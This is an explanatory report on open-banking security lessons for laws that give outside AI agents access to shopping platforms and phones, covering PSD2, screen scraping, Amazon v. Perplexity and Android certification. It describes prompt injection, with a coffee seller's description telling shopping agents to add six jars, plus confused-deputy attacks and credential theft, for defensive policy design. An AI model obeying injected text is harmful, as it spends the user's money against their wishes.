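# Security lessons from open banking for giving outside AI agents access to platforms

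## Open banking, AI agents and the attacks a mandate must withstand

Open banking is the set of rules and standards under which banks let outside companies read customers' accounts, or start payments from them, when the customer agrees. The UK and the EU required it of their banks from January 2018. *Opening doors to open finance* (Eroglu, Cornelli and colleagues, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, reports that 95 jurisdictions had some policy framework for open banking, or for its extension to other financial products, by 2024.

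Lawmakers are now applying the same idea to AI agents, programs that use a language model to act on a user's behalf. An access mandate is a law or binding order that requires a phone maker, shop or social network to let in outside agents. Anyone drafting one has to settle questions that banking regulators faced a decade ago, such as which companies may connect, how much they may do, and who pays when money goes missing.

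### Reading an account and starting a payment

Open banking involves a customer, the bank that holds the customer's account, and a third-party provider, an outside company that is given access to the account. Some providers only read account data, such as a budgeting app that shows balances and transactions from several banks on one screen. Others start payments, usually for an online shop that wants to be paid straight from the customer's account to avoid card fees. Eroglu and colleagues call these two kinds of permission read access and write access. A company that misuses read access exposes private information, while one that misuses write access can move money.

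The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), sets separate conditions for companies that read accounts and companies that start payments. A company that reads accounts may open only those the customer has designated, and may use the data only for the service the customer asked for. A company that starts payments must identify itself to the bank each time, may not hold the customer's money in the process, and may not change the amount, the payee or any other feature of the payment. Neither kind of company needs a contract with the bank. Without that provision, there would effectively be no mandate, because a bank could keep a rival out by refusing to negotiate.

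Suppose Maya, who banks in the UK, is buying £60 of groceries online. She taps "pay by bank" and picks her bank from a list. A third-party provider hired by the shop creates an order to pay £60 from Maya's account to the shop's. The provider sends this order to Maya's bank over a dedicated interface, a documented connection (API) built for outside software and separate from the screens people use. Her bank's app then opens on her phone, shows her the amount and the payee, and asks her to prove who she is with two independent factors, typically possession of the phone and a fingerprint. The bank does this under an EU and UK rule called strong customer authentication.

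Open Banking Limited, the company that maintains the UK standards, publishes standard payment journeys that banks must follow. If the provider has supplied a complete payment order, the bank must send the customer straight back to the provider after authentication, without adding any steps. The bank then tells the provider what it knows about the payment's progress, and the provider tells the shop, which can start packing the goods.

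So far the provider has only passed a message. Maya's bank moves the money over an ordinary payment system, usually Faster Payments (Delesalle and Davey, 2026, *Open Banking Payments & Fraud Monitor*). The shop normally sees the £60 within seconds, but the two banks settle later. Faster Payments totals what each bank owes the others, and the banks pay the net amounts across accounts at the Bank of England several times each working day. The provider never holds Maya's money or, in this journey, sees her password.

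The UK standards also include variable recurring payments, which are much closer to what an AI agent would need. The customer authenticates once to set up a consent with limits attached. The provider can then start later payments within those limits without going back to the customer each time.

### Why the UK and the EU imposed it

The UK adopted open banking because competition between banks was weak. In August 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that older and larger banks did not have to compete hard enough for customers. Only 3% of personal customers and 4% of business customers switched banks each year, although a personal customer in Great Britain could save an average of £92 a year by switching. The CMA expected open banking to increase competition by letting customers manage accounts with several providers through one app and compare products against their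 own needs.

The CMA put the remedy into a legal order dated 2 February 2017. According to its *Retail Banking Market Investigation Explanatory Note* (2017), the order created a new body to write common standards, chaired by a trustee whose appointment the CMA had to approve, and required the banks to use their "best endeavours" to make that body do its job. The nine largest banks had to build and pay for the system. Out-Law News reported in *CMA order puts onus on industry to set detail of open banking* that their deadline was 13 January 2018, the day PSD2 was also due to take effect in the UK.

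In the EU, by contrast, outside companies were connecting to banks before they had a legal right of access. By the early 2010s, payment firms had built what the European Parliament and Council called a "software bridge" between a merchant's website and the payer's online bank. The payment law of 2007 did not cover these firms, so they were not necessarily supervised by any authority, and it was unclear who was liable when a payment went wrong. PSD2 both regulated the firms and gave them a right of access.

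Colangelo and Khandelwal (2025), in *The many shades of open banking*, find that competition was the primary rationale in both the UK and the EU, and that their models differ mainly in technique. The EU's PSD2 left the choice of technology open, whereas the UK prescribed a single standard. The paper also warns that a policy aimed at competition and consumer choice can unintentionally harm privacy and security. That warning applies to agents too. As in the EU, an access mandate would partly regulate an existing practice, because agents already shop and browse by operating screens made for people.

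Open Banking Limited counted 40.16 million open banking payments in the UK in June 2026, up from almost 33 million the previous November (Open Banking Limited, 2026). The total since launch has passed one billion. Of the June payments, 32.43 million were single payments and 7.73 million were variable recurring payments for "sweeping", which means moving money between a customer's own accounts. Software made 2.81 billion requests to the banks' interfaces that month. Even if every payment took several requests, most of that traffic must have been software reading accounts.

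It is harder to tell how many people use open banking. The figure usually quoted is user connections, which stood at 18.81 million in June 2026, down 4.2% from the previous month. According to the notes to Open Banking Limited's *API Performance Stats*, someone who uses open banking with two bank brands counts twice. The data also leave out customers of banks outside the nine largest banking groups. Official publications tend to blur the difference between connections and people. Murray and Buckenham (2025), in *Open Banking and Open Finance in the UK*, a research note for the financial regulator, give 13.3 million "active users" for March 2025, which appears to be the same count under another name. Delesalle and Davey put regular use at one in five UK residents or more, which would be roughly 14 million people.

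Few companies seek access through open banking. In August 2026 Open Banking Limited listed 238 third-party providers and 88 account providers, and 140 regulated firms had at least one service live with customers. A regulator can know each of them by name. It is much less obvious that a regulator could do the same with companies that run AI agents.

### What an agent does on a platform

An AI agent works in a loop. The user states a goal, and the language model receives it with a description of the available actions, such as searching, opening a page, adding an item to a basket or paying. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, usually as text. The model then picks the next action, and the loop continues until the model outputs that the task is finished. The agent provider is the company or person that operates the agent. The platform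 is the online service, shop or phone operating system on which the agent acts.

Maya has grown tired of placing her weekly order. She has an account with a large shopping platform, where independent sellers list their goods beside the platform's own. She gives the job to an outside agent that the platform neither built nor chose. For 90 days, the agent may order groceries for delivery only to her home, spending up to £100 an order and £300 a month. This authority and its limits are her delegation. Each week the agent reads her list, searches for the items, compares prices, looks through descriptions and reviews, replaces anything out of stock, and checks out with her saved card.

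Maya's account allows far more than her delegation does. Anyone in full control of it could read years of orders, add a new address and send a £900 television there. Somebody therefore has to enforce the delegation's limits, and the wording has to be exact enough to enforce. For example, if "£300 a month" means £300 in any 30 days, the agent can spend at most £900 over the 90-day delegation. If it means £300 per calendar month, the ceiling is usually £1,200, because 90 days usually touch four calendar months. The limits cap what Maya can lose, but they don't specify which seller the agent should buy from, what a fair price is, or whether a £70 hamper of chocolates counts as groceries.

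### Three ways to attack the arrangement

**Credential theft** means stealing a password, login session or access token and using it to pose as its owner. An access token is a revocable digital key that lets software do specified things without the user's password. Credential theft already happens in open banking. Delesalle and Davey describe criminals who manipulate customers into giving away their login details, and who then benefit from payment services designed to be quick and easy. A thief who broke into the agent provider's servers and copied Maya's token could place orders as her agent until someone revoked it. Finding her password there would give the thief access to her whole account.

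A **confused deputy** is a program that an attacker tricks into using its legitimate authority on the attacker's behalf, to do something the attacker isn't authorized to do. The attacker doesn't need to steal credentials, because the request comes from a properly identified agent and is of a kind that agent is allowed to make. Maya's agent provider, for example, holds tokens for many customers. A dishonest seller could sign up as one of them and submit an order for the seller's own overpriced olive oil under Maya's customer number. If the provider's server failed to check who was asking, Maya would be charged for the order.

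**Prompt injection** is text placed where an agent will read it, which the agent obeys as if its user had written it. It works because a language model receives the user's instructions and the material it is working with as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell which words it should obey. For example, a seller could write in the description of a jar of coffee that shopping assistants must add six jars to complete the order, and Maya's agent might add them. If the basket still came to less than £100 and went to her home, the order would be within every limit she had set.

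The last two attacks overlap. The coffee seller has no authority over Maya's account, so it uses injected text to exploit the agent's authority, which makes the agent a confused deputy. The two attacks still need separate treatment because the customer-number trick would also work on a conventional program with no language model. A developer can prevent this trick by checking, on every request, that the person asking owns the account that will be charged, but there is no equally simple check for text injected into a product description.

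Authorised push payment fraud resembles prompt injection, but it targets people. A criminal deceives a customer into making a payment. The customer passes strong customer authentication and approves the right amount to the wrong person, so the payment breaks no access rule. According to Delesalle and Davey, this kind of deception, rather than stolen logins, accounts for more than two thirds of the fraud cases that banks report in open banking payments. Good access control pushes criminals towards deceiving whoever holds the authority to pay, and once Maya delegates her shopping, her AI agent holds part of that authority.

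### From banks to phones and shops

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted a binding decision under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. The decision, described in the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), requires Google to let rival AI assistants perform actions in Android apps for the user, such as booking a taxi. Users are due to benefit from July 2027. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner put forward a draft bill in June 2026. His office's summary, *AI AGENT Act*, says the bill would guarantee agents secure access to certain large online platforms and create a federal registry of trusted agents. The motive in both cases is close to the CMA's in 2016. Google's own assistant has full access to Android functions that its competitors can reach only in part,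 and Warner's office wants to avoid a market dominated by a few major players. The Android decision is subject to review by the courts, and neither measure binds a British shopping platform, so Maya's case remains an illustration of where such duties could lead.

Open banking is the obvious model for the security that both sponsors promise, but the provider that handled Maya's £60 payment ran fixed code. Its developers had specified every step in advance. The amount and the payee were in labelled fields, so a programmer could implement PSD2's ban on changing them and an auditor could test it. A product description containing an instruction to pay someone else would have had no effect, because the software never read product descriptions.

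To choose groceries, Maya's agent has to read product descriptions, reviews and sellers' messages, and it decides what to do next from the text in front of it. Some of that text comes from Maya and the platform, but the descriptions, reviews and messages come from strangers, any of whom may have written them to influence the agent. A regulator can vet the company that runs the agent, and the platform can confirm that the agent's token is valid and its order is within bounds, but the agent may still be buying coffee because a coffee seller told it to.

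## Replacing shared passwords and screen scraping with a dedicated interface

A platform can check an agent's token only if it issues tokens. For years banks issued none to outside companies. A customer who wanted to use a budgeting app typed their online banking username and password into it, and the app logged in to the bank as the customer and read or operated the screens made for people. The industry calls this screen scraping.

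### How scraping worked in finance

Suppose Maya had signed up for such an app in 2012. The app's server would have stored her username, her password and often the answers to her security questions. Each night it would have logged in to the bank's website as Maya and extracted the dates and amounts of her transactions from the page's code.

Storing passwords for screen scraping is riskier than storing them to check logins. A bank can keep a scrambled version of each password (a hash), because it only has to test whether what the customer types produces the same hash. A scraping app has to enter the real password in the bank's form, so it must store a copy it can decrypt. A thief who broke into the app's server and found the decryption key would have working logins for every customer at every bank they had connected.

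Maya's login would arrive from a data centre instead of her home, along with thousands of other customers' logins from the same few internet addresses. The bank might notice this without knowing the cause, because criminals who test stolen passwords in bulk produce much the same pattern. Either way the password was correct, and nothing in the request reliably identified the company that had sent it.

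A password also can't be limited to read-only access. An app that needed only Maya's balance could open her statements and her list of payees, and it could move money if her bank asked for nothing beyond the password. One-time codes did not solve this. Sofort, a German payment company, asked shoppers to type both their banking PIN and the code for the transfer into its own page, then made the transfer from inside their accounts. Its customers got used to entering banking codes on a page that did not belong to their bank, a habit that phishing gangs exploit.

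Banks complained that scrapers took too much data. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told shareholders in April 2016 that outside companies collected far more data than they needed, often for years after the customer had signed up. Dimon had a commercial interest in saying so, but some of the apps' users made a similar complaint in a class action against Plaid, an American company that connects apps to bank accounts. They alleged that Plaid took more data than the apps required and imitated banks' login screens. Plaid denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $58 million to settle the case.

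Disconnecting a single app was awkward. Maya could change her password, but that disconnected every app she used, including the ones she wanted to keep. The bank could block the app's servers, but that cut off all the app's customers.

Banks also tried to stop scraping by contract. German banks' standard terms forbade customers from entering their codes on outside payment sites. In 2016 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, found that these terms broke competition law because they shut out services such as Sofort. German banks therefore could not use those terms to keep out scraping services, which they also could not reliably identify.

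### What the EU's technical standards required

PSD2 left the technical details to a separate regulation, Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389, most of which applied from 14 September 2019. The regulation allowed a bank either to build a dedicated interface or to let third-party providers in through its ordinary online banking. It ended anonymous access by requiring providers to identify themselves with a digital certificate in both cases. The certificate is a file, signed by an approved issuer, that contains the provider's name, its licence number and the services its licence covers.

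PSD2 also gave providers a right of access, which mattered because identification alone would have made it easier for a bank to block its rivals.

A bank that had to give rivals access could still offer them a slow or unreliable interface. The regulation therefore required a dedicated interface to match the availability and performance of the bank's own online channel, and made banks publish quarterly statistics for both the interface and the channel. A provider could then compare them and cite the figures in a complaint to the regulator.

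The fallback was harder to agree on. The European Banking Authority, the EU agency that drafted the standards, had left it out. Payment companies that relied on scraping feared being left with bad interfaces, and in May 2017 the European Commission proposed letting them use customers' screens whenever an interface failed. The Authority objected that banks would have to pay for two systems and that the fallback would hold back the development of common interfaces. The final text kept the fallback but let banks earn an exemption from it.

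Under the rule, a provider may presume that an interface has broken down when five requests in a row get no reply within 30 seconds. The provider may then use the customer's online banking until the interface recovers. It still has to identify itself, take only the data its service needs, keep a log of what it took, and justify the access to the regulator on request.

To earn the exemption, a bank must show its national regulator that the interface performs as required, that providers have used it widely for at least three months, and that the bank fixes problems promptly. If the interface falls short for more than two consecutive weeks, the regulator must withdraw the exemption, and the bank then has at most two months to set up the fallback. A bank with a good interface therefore avoids paying for a second system.

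The Commission's June 2023 proposal to replace PSD2 would make dedicated interfaces the norm and end the general duty to maintain a permanent fallback. If an interface failed and the bank offered no quick alternative, a provider could ask the regulator for permission to access accounts through the screens customers use.

### How far scraping has ended

In the EU, anonymous scraping of payment accounts (the everyday accounts that PSD2 covers) has been unlawful since the standards took effect. Software that identifies itself may still go through customers' screens if the bank chose that option or its dedicated interface has failed. The UK kept these rules after Brexit and then tightened them. Since May 2023, most UK banks have had to offer a dedicated interface for personal and small business payment accounts. The heavy traffic on UK banks' interfaces shows that a lot of software has switched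 to them.

PSD2 gave no right of access to most savings products, mortgages, pensions or investments, so an app that shows a customer's whole finances may still have to scrape some of the data. Nobody can measure precisely how much scraping happens, because successful scraping looks like a customer logging in.

The United States had no equivalent deadline. Large American banks and the companies that connect apps to them negotiated contracts instead, and moved much of their traffic to dedicated interfaces. Many smaller banks never built a dedicated interface, and scraping continued there. A federal data-access rule finalised in October 2024 was meant to speed up the change, but it was challenged in court before any bank had to comply.

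The move away from shared passwords and screen scraping was most complete where a law gave outside companies a better alternative. Banning scraping without providing an alternative would have cut customers off from services they were using.

### Agents bring scraping back

Language models have removed much of the labour that used to limit scraping. In 2012, a developer had to write scraping code for each bank and repair it whenever a page changed. An agent that operates a browser now uses a language model to find the search box and the "buy" button from a picture of the page or from its code, so the same agent can try almost any website. Android's screen automation feature extends the technique to phone apps.

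Maya's grocery agent could get into her shopping account in three ways. The oldest is a stored password, which has the same weaknesses it had in banking. The agent provider can encrypt the password and hide it from the language model, so that injected text can't make the model reveal it. But the provider's software must still be able to use the password, and once the software has logged in, the agent can act anywhere in the account.

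The agent can also work inside a session that Maya has already opened. When she logs in, the platform gives her browser a session cookie, a long random string that the browser sends back with every request to show that she has logged in. A thief who copies the cookie can often use the account without her password or second factor, since Maya has already supplied both. Platforms limit the damage by ending sessions after a time and asking for the password again before sensitive changes.

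The risk of session theft depends heavily on where the session is kept. A thief has to infect Maya's laptop to steal a session kept there, but if the agent runs in a browser on the provider's servers, a single break-in could expose every customer's session. Even when the session stays on her laptop, the provider's servers may send the browser its instructions, so an attacker who controlled those servers could misdirect the agent without stealing the session.

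The third route is a dedicated interface. The platform gives the agent an access token that allows only certain actions, and Maya can cancel it separately.

| Route | What a thief gains | What the platform sees | How to cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored password | The whole account, plus any other account with the same password, until Maya changes it | A correct login, often from the agent provider's servers | Change the password, which disconnects every other agent that uses it |
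| The user's logged-in session | Most of the account until the session ends, except actions that need a fresh login | A browser that is already logged in, often on Maya's own device | End the session, which also logs Maya out of that browser if she shares it with the agent |
| Dedicated interface | The actions the token allows, until it expires or someone revokes it | A named agent provider acting for Maya | Revoke the token for Maya alone, or the provider's access for all its customers |

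If Maya's agent uses her password or an ordinary session, only the agent's own software enforces her £100 cap and the rule that orders go to her home address, and nothing at the platform stops the agent on day 91. With a dedicated interface, the platform can reject a £900 television, delivery to a new address or an order placed after the delegation has expired.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main court case on screen-operating agents concerns the logged-in session. Perplexity, an American AI company, makes a browser, Comet, with a built-in agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find a product on Amazon, the Assistant may send a screenshot or a copy of the page's code to Perplexity's servers. The servers return instructions, which the browser carries out on the user's computer. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports from the company's court brief that Perplexity deletes this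 material within 30 days and receives nothing that the user could not see in the browser window. That can still be a lot of information if the window shows past orders. Perplexity has also said that users' login details stay on their own computers, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

The two companies had clashed over an earlier Perplexity service that shopped through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that customers of that service could have trouble returning goods. It wrote that Perplexity had agreed to keep agents out of the store until the companies reached terms, but had then changed course. Amazon first noticed Comet's agent in its store in early August 2025.

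Every browser sends websites a short line of text identifying itself, called the user-agent string. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon's complaint, filed in November 2025, alleged that Comet sent the same string as Google's Chrome. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity had declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Perplexity had a reason to decline, because Amazon had already told the company that its agents were not welcome and no law required Amazon to admit them. Licensed providers under PSD2 did not have this problem, because the law required banks to give them access.

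Amazon sued Perplexity under California's anti-hacking law and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. She found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, whatever permission its customers had given, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity’s Comet* reports that the order barred Comet's agent from password-protected Amazon accounts and required Perplexity to destroy the data it had collected. The order never took effect because the appeals court put it on hold while hearing the case.

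The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026 because it found that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. The judges held that "whoever" in the statute means a person, and that the Assistant is a tool. Every request went through the user's computer, so Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The court stopped there and did not decide whether a customer's permission can override a shop's refusal.

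The court let stand its earlier ruling against Power Ventures, a company whose own systems had caused messages to be sent directly on Facebook, but found that the facts here were different. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary people who use an AI browser into criminals. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its claim that the Assistant might miss the best price, and were not persuaded by its cybersecurity concerns. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* points out that the court was assessing Amazon's chances on an early record. The ruling doesn't establish that agents in logged-in sessions are safe.

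The ruling is also narrow because it covers only two anti-hacking statutes and one product. A court could rule differently on an agent that has more autonomy or whose servers contact the shop directly. A footnote preserves Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the decision but warned that Perplexity might still face legal trouble. In comments on the post, the law professor Eric Goldman asked what the ruling means for Perplexity's users, who now count as the ones accessing Amazon.

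The decision gives developers a legal reason to run agents through the user's own device. This design helps security by avoiding a central store of passwords and sessions, but also makes it hardest for the platform to tell the agent from its customer.

Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August. It argued that website owners are best placed to guard against agents' "rogue actions and unintended consequences", according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court denied the request on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

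On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law. According to Constantin (2026), *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court with a statement contradicted by data from Perplexity's own servers. The August ruling depended on how the Assistant communicated, so a different factual record could change the result.

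Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the evening before. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that whatever a user shares goes into secure storage, which Muse can use without seeing the passwords in it. Both descriptions could be true, because such storage keeps a password away from the language model but still leaves Meta holding a credential that opens the customer's account.

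The episode also shows that a platform can sometimes detect an agent that hasn't identified itself. However, the platform has to guess from the traffic, and it blocks a customer if it guesses wrong.

### When a mandate should allow agents on the screen

The best argument for agents that operate the screen is that they need no cooperation from the platform. Most online services have no interface through which an outside agent can shop, and a dominant service has little reason to build one. Amazon offers its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and a customer who can only use Rufus is less likely to find that another shop is cheaper. The Ninth Circuit took this argument seriously, and Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Using the screen also makes it harder for platforms to cheat, because a shop can leave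 discounts out of its interface for agents but can hardly hide them from its own customers.

By contrast, an agent that works through the user's screen can do everything the user can, even if the user meant to delegate much less. The platform has no record of the limits Maya set, so it can't enforce them or show afterwards whether the agent exceeded them. The agent also sees everything on the page, whereas a dedicated interface could return only the product and the price.

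A mandate should therefore make the dedicated interface the normal route and the screen a fallback. PSD2's test for starting the fallback, five unanswered requests, is a reasonable way to detect an outage, and an agent could switch automatically when that happens. But the test needs some adapting, because a shop's interface can answer every request within a second and still lack the function for replacing out-of-stock items. A regulator is better placed than an agent provider to judge whether Maya's agent can do through the interface what she can do on the website, because the provider would like the wider access. Until a platform has built a working interface, agents should be allowed to use the fallback.

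The conditions for using the screen as a fallback can stay close to PSD2's. An agent using the screen should identify itself in a way that a rival cannot copy, so a user-agent string is not enough. In return, the platform should not be able to block it merely for being an agent. The agent's provider should keep a log, take only the data the task needs, and return to the interface once it works. A mandate should also exclude stored passwords, because the agent can use a session instead.

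Ideally, the platform would open a separate session for the agent when Maya approves it, with the same screens but with address changes blocked and her spending limits attached. She could then end the agent's session without logging herself out. PSD2's option of identified access through online banking is a precedent for identifying the agent, but not for these limits. If the platform offers only Maya's ordinary session, her agent could still search and fill the basket, but she should do the checkout herself, because only she can keep the order within £100 at that point.

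As in banking, a platform could be exempt from providing these sessions if its interface performs well, and could lose the exemption if the interface stays below standard for more than two weeks.

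## Registering and certifying the companies that run agents

In open banking, a financial regulator rather than the bank decides which outside companies may connect. The regulator licenses them, a public directory lists them, and the bank's server checks every caller's licence and permitted role. A mandate for AI agents needs some version of each step. It also needs a way to check how the software behaves after the company has been approved, which banking regulators could mostly do without.

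### How a company gets into open banking

Under PSD2, a company applies to the financial regulator in its home country, which in the UK is the Financial Conduct Authority. The applicant describes its business, names its owners and managers, and submits a security policy covering its main risks, how it protects customer data and how it will handle incidents. A company that starts payments must also have €50,000 of capital. One that only reads accounts needs no minimum capital and goes through a lighter registration. The regulator has three months to decide once the application is complete.

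Both kinds of company need professional indemnity insurance or a comparable guarantee, so that a small firm can pay claims larger than its own funds. The minimum cover rises with the size and risk of the business. Some firms had trouble finding an insurer, and in 2023 the European Commission proposed letting account-reading companies hold €50,000 of capital instead when they first apply. Agent providers could have more trouble, because insurers have little claims history for software that misreads an instruction. A mandate that requires cover nobody sells will keep out the new companies it was meant to help.

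Once the regulator approves a company, it lists the company and the services it may offer in a public register. In the UK, Open Banking Limited also runs a directory built for software. It records each provider's products and the certificates they use, so a bank's server can look up a provider automatically.

When the provider handling Maya's £60 grocery payment connects to her bank, the two servers exchange certificates. The bank's server checks that an approved issuer signed the provider's certificate and that the certificate has not expired or been revoked. The certificate contains a public key, a long number that anyone may know. The provider's server proves that it holds the matching private key by signing data from that connection. An impostor who had copied only the certificate could not do this. The bank's server also checks the provider's role and rejects any payment order from a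 company licensed only to read accounts.

These checks depend on someone keeping the records current. If a regulator withdraws a company's licence, its certificate keeps working until the issuer revokes it or the bank consults the register. Companies can also lose their certificates when nothing about their software has changed, as British providers lost their EU certificates when the UK left the EU's single market at the end of 2020. The Financial Conduct Authority had to amend its rules so that UK banks could accept other certificates.

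The certificate also names the licensed company, which the customer may not have heard of. A budgeting app often connects through a licensed specialist, and the UK directory has a field for the business on whose behalf the software runs. Agents may add another company to the chain. Maya might use one company's shopping app, which runs on an agent built by a second company, which sends its text to a language model hosted by a third.

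### Australia's accreditation tiers

Australia's Consumer Data Right, a data-sharing law that began with banking, gives companies several ways to get access to customer data. The competition regulator, the ACCC, grants "unrestricted" accreditation to companies that supply an independent auditor's report on their information security, carry adequate insurance and join an outside complaints scheme. A company with "sponsored" accreditation can assess and attest to its own security, but a sponsor with unrestricted accreditation has to collect the data from the bank for it. Companies called representatives have no accreditation and work under contract with a company that has unrestricted accreditation, which is responsible for what they do with the data.

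Sponsorship makes entry cheaper for a small company by making a larger one responsible for it. But the small company then depends on its sponsor, which may sell a competing product, and the data still ends up on the small company's servers, where security may be worse.

The tiers were designed for reading data, so they offer little guidance on software that spends money, but the idea adapts well. A two-person company could write Maya's grocery agent while a sponsor held the platform access keys, checked each order against her limits and took responsibility for breaches. A mandate could also tie the tier to the agent's powers, with light registration for an agent that fills a basket and full certification for one that pays.

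### What Google has to open on Android

The Android decision of July 2026 covers 11 features, listed in the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Google may require certification for five of them but must open the other six to any app.

| Feature | What a rival assistant can do with it | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button | Open over whatever is on the screen | No |
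| Always-on hotword detection | Wake when the user says a phrase, even with the screen off | No |
| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| System-level on-device models | Use AI models that come installed on the phone | No |
| On-device model implementation | Install and run its own models on the same terms as Google's | No |
| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |
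| Centralised access to apps' data | Search, in one place, the data that apps store on the phone and share with assistants | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Offer suggestions unprompted, based on the screen, location and other signals | Yes |
| Structured on-device integration | Carry out tasks that apps make available, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate apps by imitating the user in a separate virtual window | Yes |
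| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, counts twelve features, seemingly because it lists integration with Google's own apps separately. The Commission treats that as part of structured integration.

Google must provide all of this for free, including on phones made by other companies, and can't reserve it for the phone's default assistant. When Google adds a function to one of the 11 features for its own services, it must give rivals that function at the same time. The user has to consent before an assistant can use any of the features.

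For the five restricted features, Google may set conditions on privacy, security and system integrity, but may not add commercial ones. The conditions must be objective and apply equally to everyone. Google's own services must meet them too, according to *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* (Bologa, 2026). An assistant's developer can apply for certification to Google or to an independent certifier. Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant if Google has a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause serious and immediate harm to users. A user can also waive certification for a particular assistant, which then gets the restricted features on that user's phone.

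Google must publish draft terms for the certification scheme by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, the day it must start accepting applications. Each assessment must be finished within four weeks of the application, so a developer who applies on the first day should have an answer about two months before the 1 August 2027 deadline for the features, which are due in Android 18. One feature, which lets several assistants listen for different hotwords at once, isn't due until 1 August 2028, in Android 19. Google has appealed to the EU's General Court, Bologa reports, but the February deadline still applies.

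### Too little control for Google, or too much

Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who both work on Android security at Google, set out the company's objections on 5 August in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*. They argue that the measures leave Google too little control over who gets deep access to a phone. Twelve people from outside companies signed in support.

They first object to ambient data being on the open list, which they say gives unvetted apps "continuous, hidden background access to microphones and screens". The Commission's account supports "unvetted", since Google can't ask for certification here. "Hidden" is harder to defend, because rivals get the live feed under the same conditions of user consent and awareness as Google's own services. But Bologa points out that a user who consents may understand why an assistant has to listen to a conversation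 and still be unable to judge whether it will keep the recording secure.

The Commission rejected Google's request to restrict the open features but left it free to ask again. Google has a good case for the restriction, because an app may need a certificate to dim the screen but not to receive a live feed from the microphone.

The objection to the user's opt-out also stands when checked against the text. Kleidermacher and Liderman warn that scammers will talk people into using it, and authorised push payment fraud is good evidence that scammers can. A criminal who can persuade someone to send their savings to a stranger can probably persuade them to change a setting. Open banking has no such opt-out, so Maya can't tell her bank to admit an unlicensed company, however much she trusts it.

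The opt-out does protect users against a certifier that is wrong or biased, and without it nobody could try an assistant that Google had turned down. Delaying the opt-out might keep most of that benefit. If it took effect only after a day, with an on-screen warning until then, a scammer would have to keep the victim persuaded overnight. Someone who wanted an unusual assistant would lose very little by waiting.

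Google's third objection is much weaker. Kleidermacher and Liderman write that independent certifiers could admit apps "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". As Wolters Kluwer reads the measures, paragraph 134 puts Google in charge of approving the certifiers, revoking certifications and appointing the body that hears appeals. Google can also suspend an assistant in an emergency. It apparently has no right to review each assistant again after an approved certifier has passed it, which limits its control, but its other powers still give it substantial oversight.

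Wolters Kluwer has the contrary worry, that Google will be certifying its own competitors. The restricted features are the ones rivals most need, because an assistant is of little use if it can't search the user's data or act in apps. Some of the conditions are also vague, such as the requirements that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" and that its developer keep up with newly discovered vulnerabilities. It is much harder for an outsider to show that a finding of inadequate hardening was wrong than to check whether an interface returns the right data. The analysis adds that the measures don't say how strong the evidence for a suspension has to be, and that Google's automated detection of harmful apps has a record of false alarms.

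The Commission was stricter with Apple. It held in an earlier decision on connecting outside products to iPhones that the platform can't have discretion over which companies benefit. According to Wolters Kluwer, the most likely explanation for the change is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than the connected devices in Apple's case.

Several safeguards limit what Google could do with this power. The four-week limit makes it harder to stall a rival, and because Gemini must meet the same conditions, an absurdly strict test would hurt Google too. The opt-out means Google can't keep an assistant off the phone of someone determined to have it, but a company that has to ask every customer to switch off a security protection will not win many customers. The independent certifiers would be the best safeguard, but they need Google's approval to operate, and a certifier that often passed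 assistants Google disliked might worry about losing that approval.

In banking, the regulator holds the powers that the Android measures give to Google. The closest equivalent here would be for the Commission or another public body to approve the certifiers and appoint whoever hears appeals. Google would keep the power of emergency suspension, because it can see an attack spreading across phones before any regulator can. Each suspension should lapse after a few days unless the public body confirms it.

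Kleidermacher and Liderman also point out that technical standards for agents are immature. ETSI, a European standards body, published its baseline security requirements for AI systems only in December 2025, and they don't address the risks specific to agents. This supports Wolters Kluwer's worry as much as it supports Google's call for caution. Whoever runs the certification scheme has to invent its tests until there are agreed ones.

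### The proposed American registry

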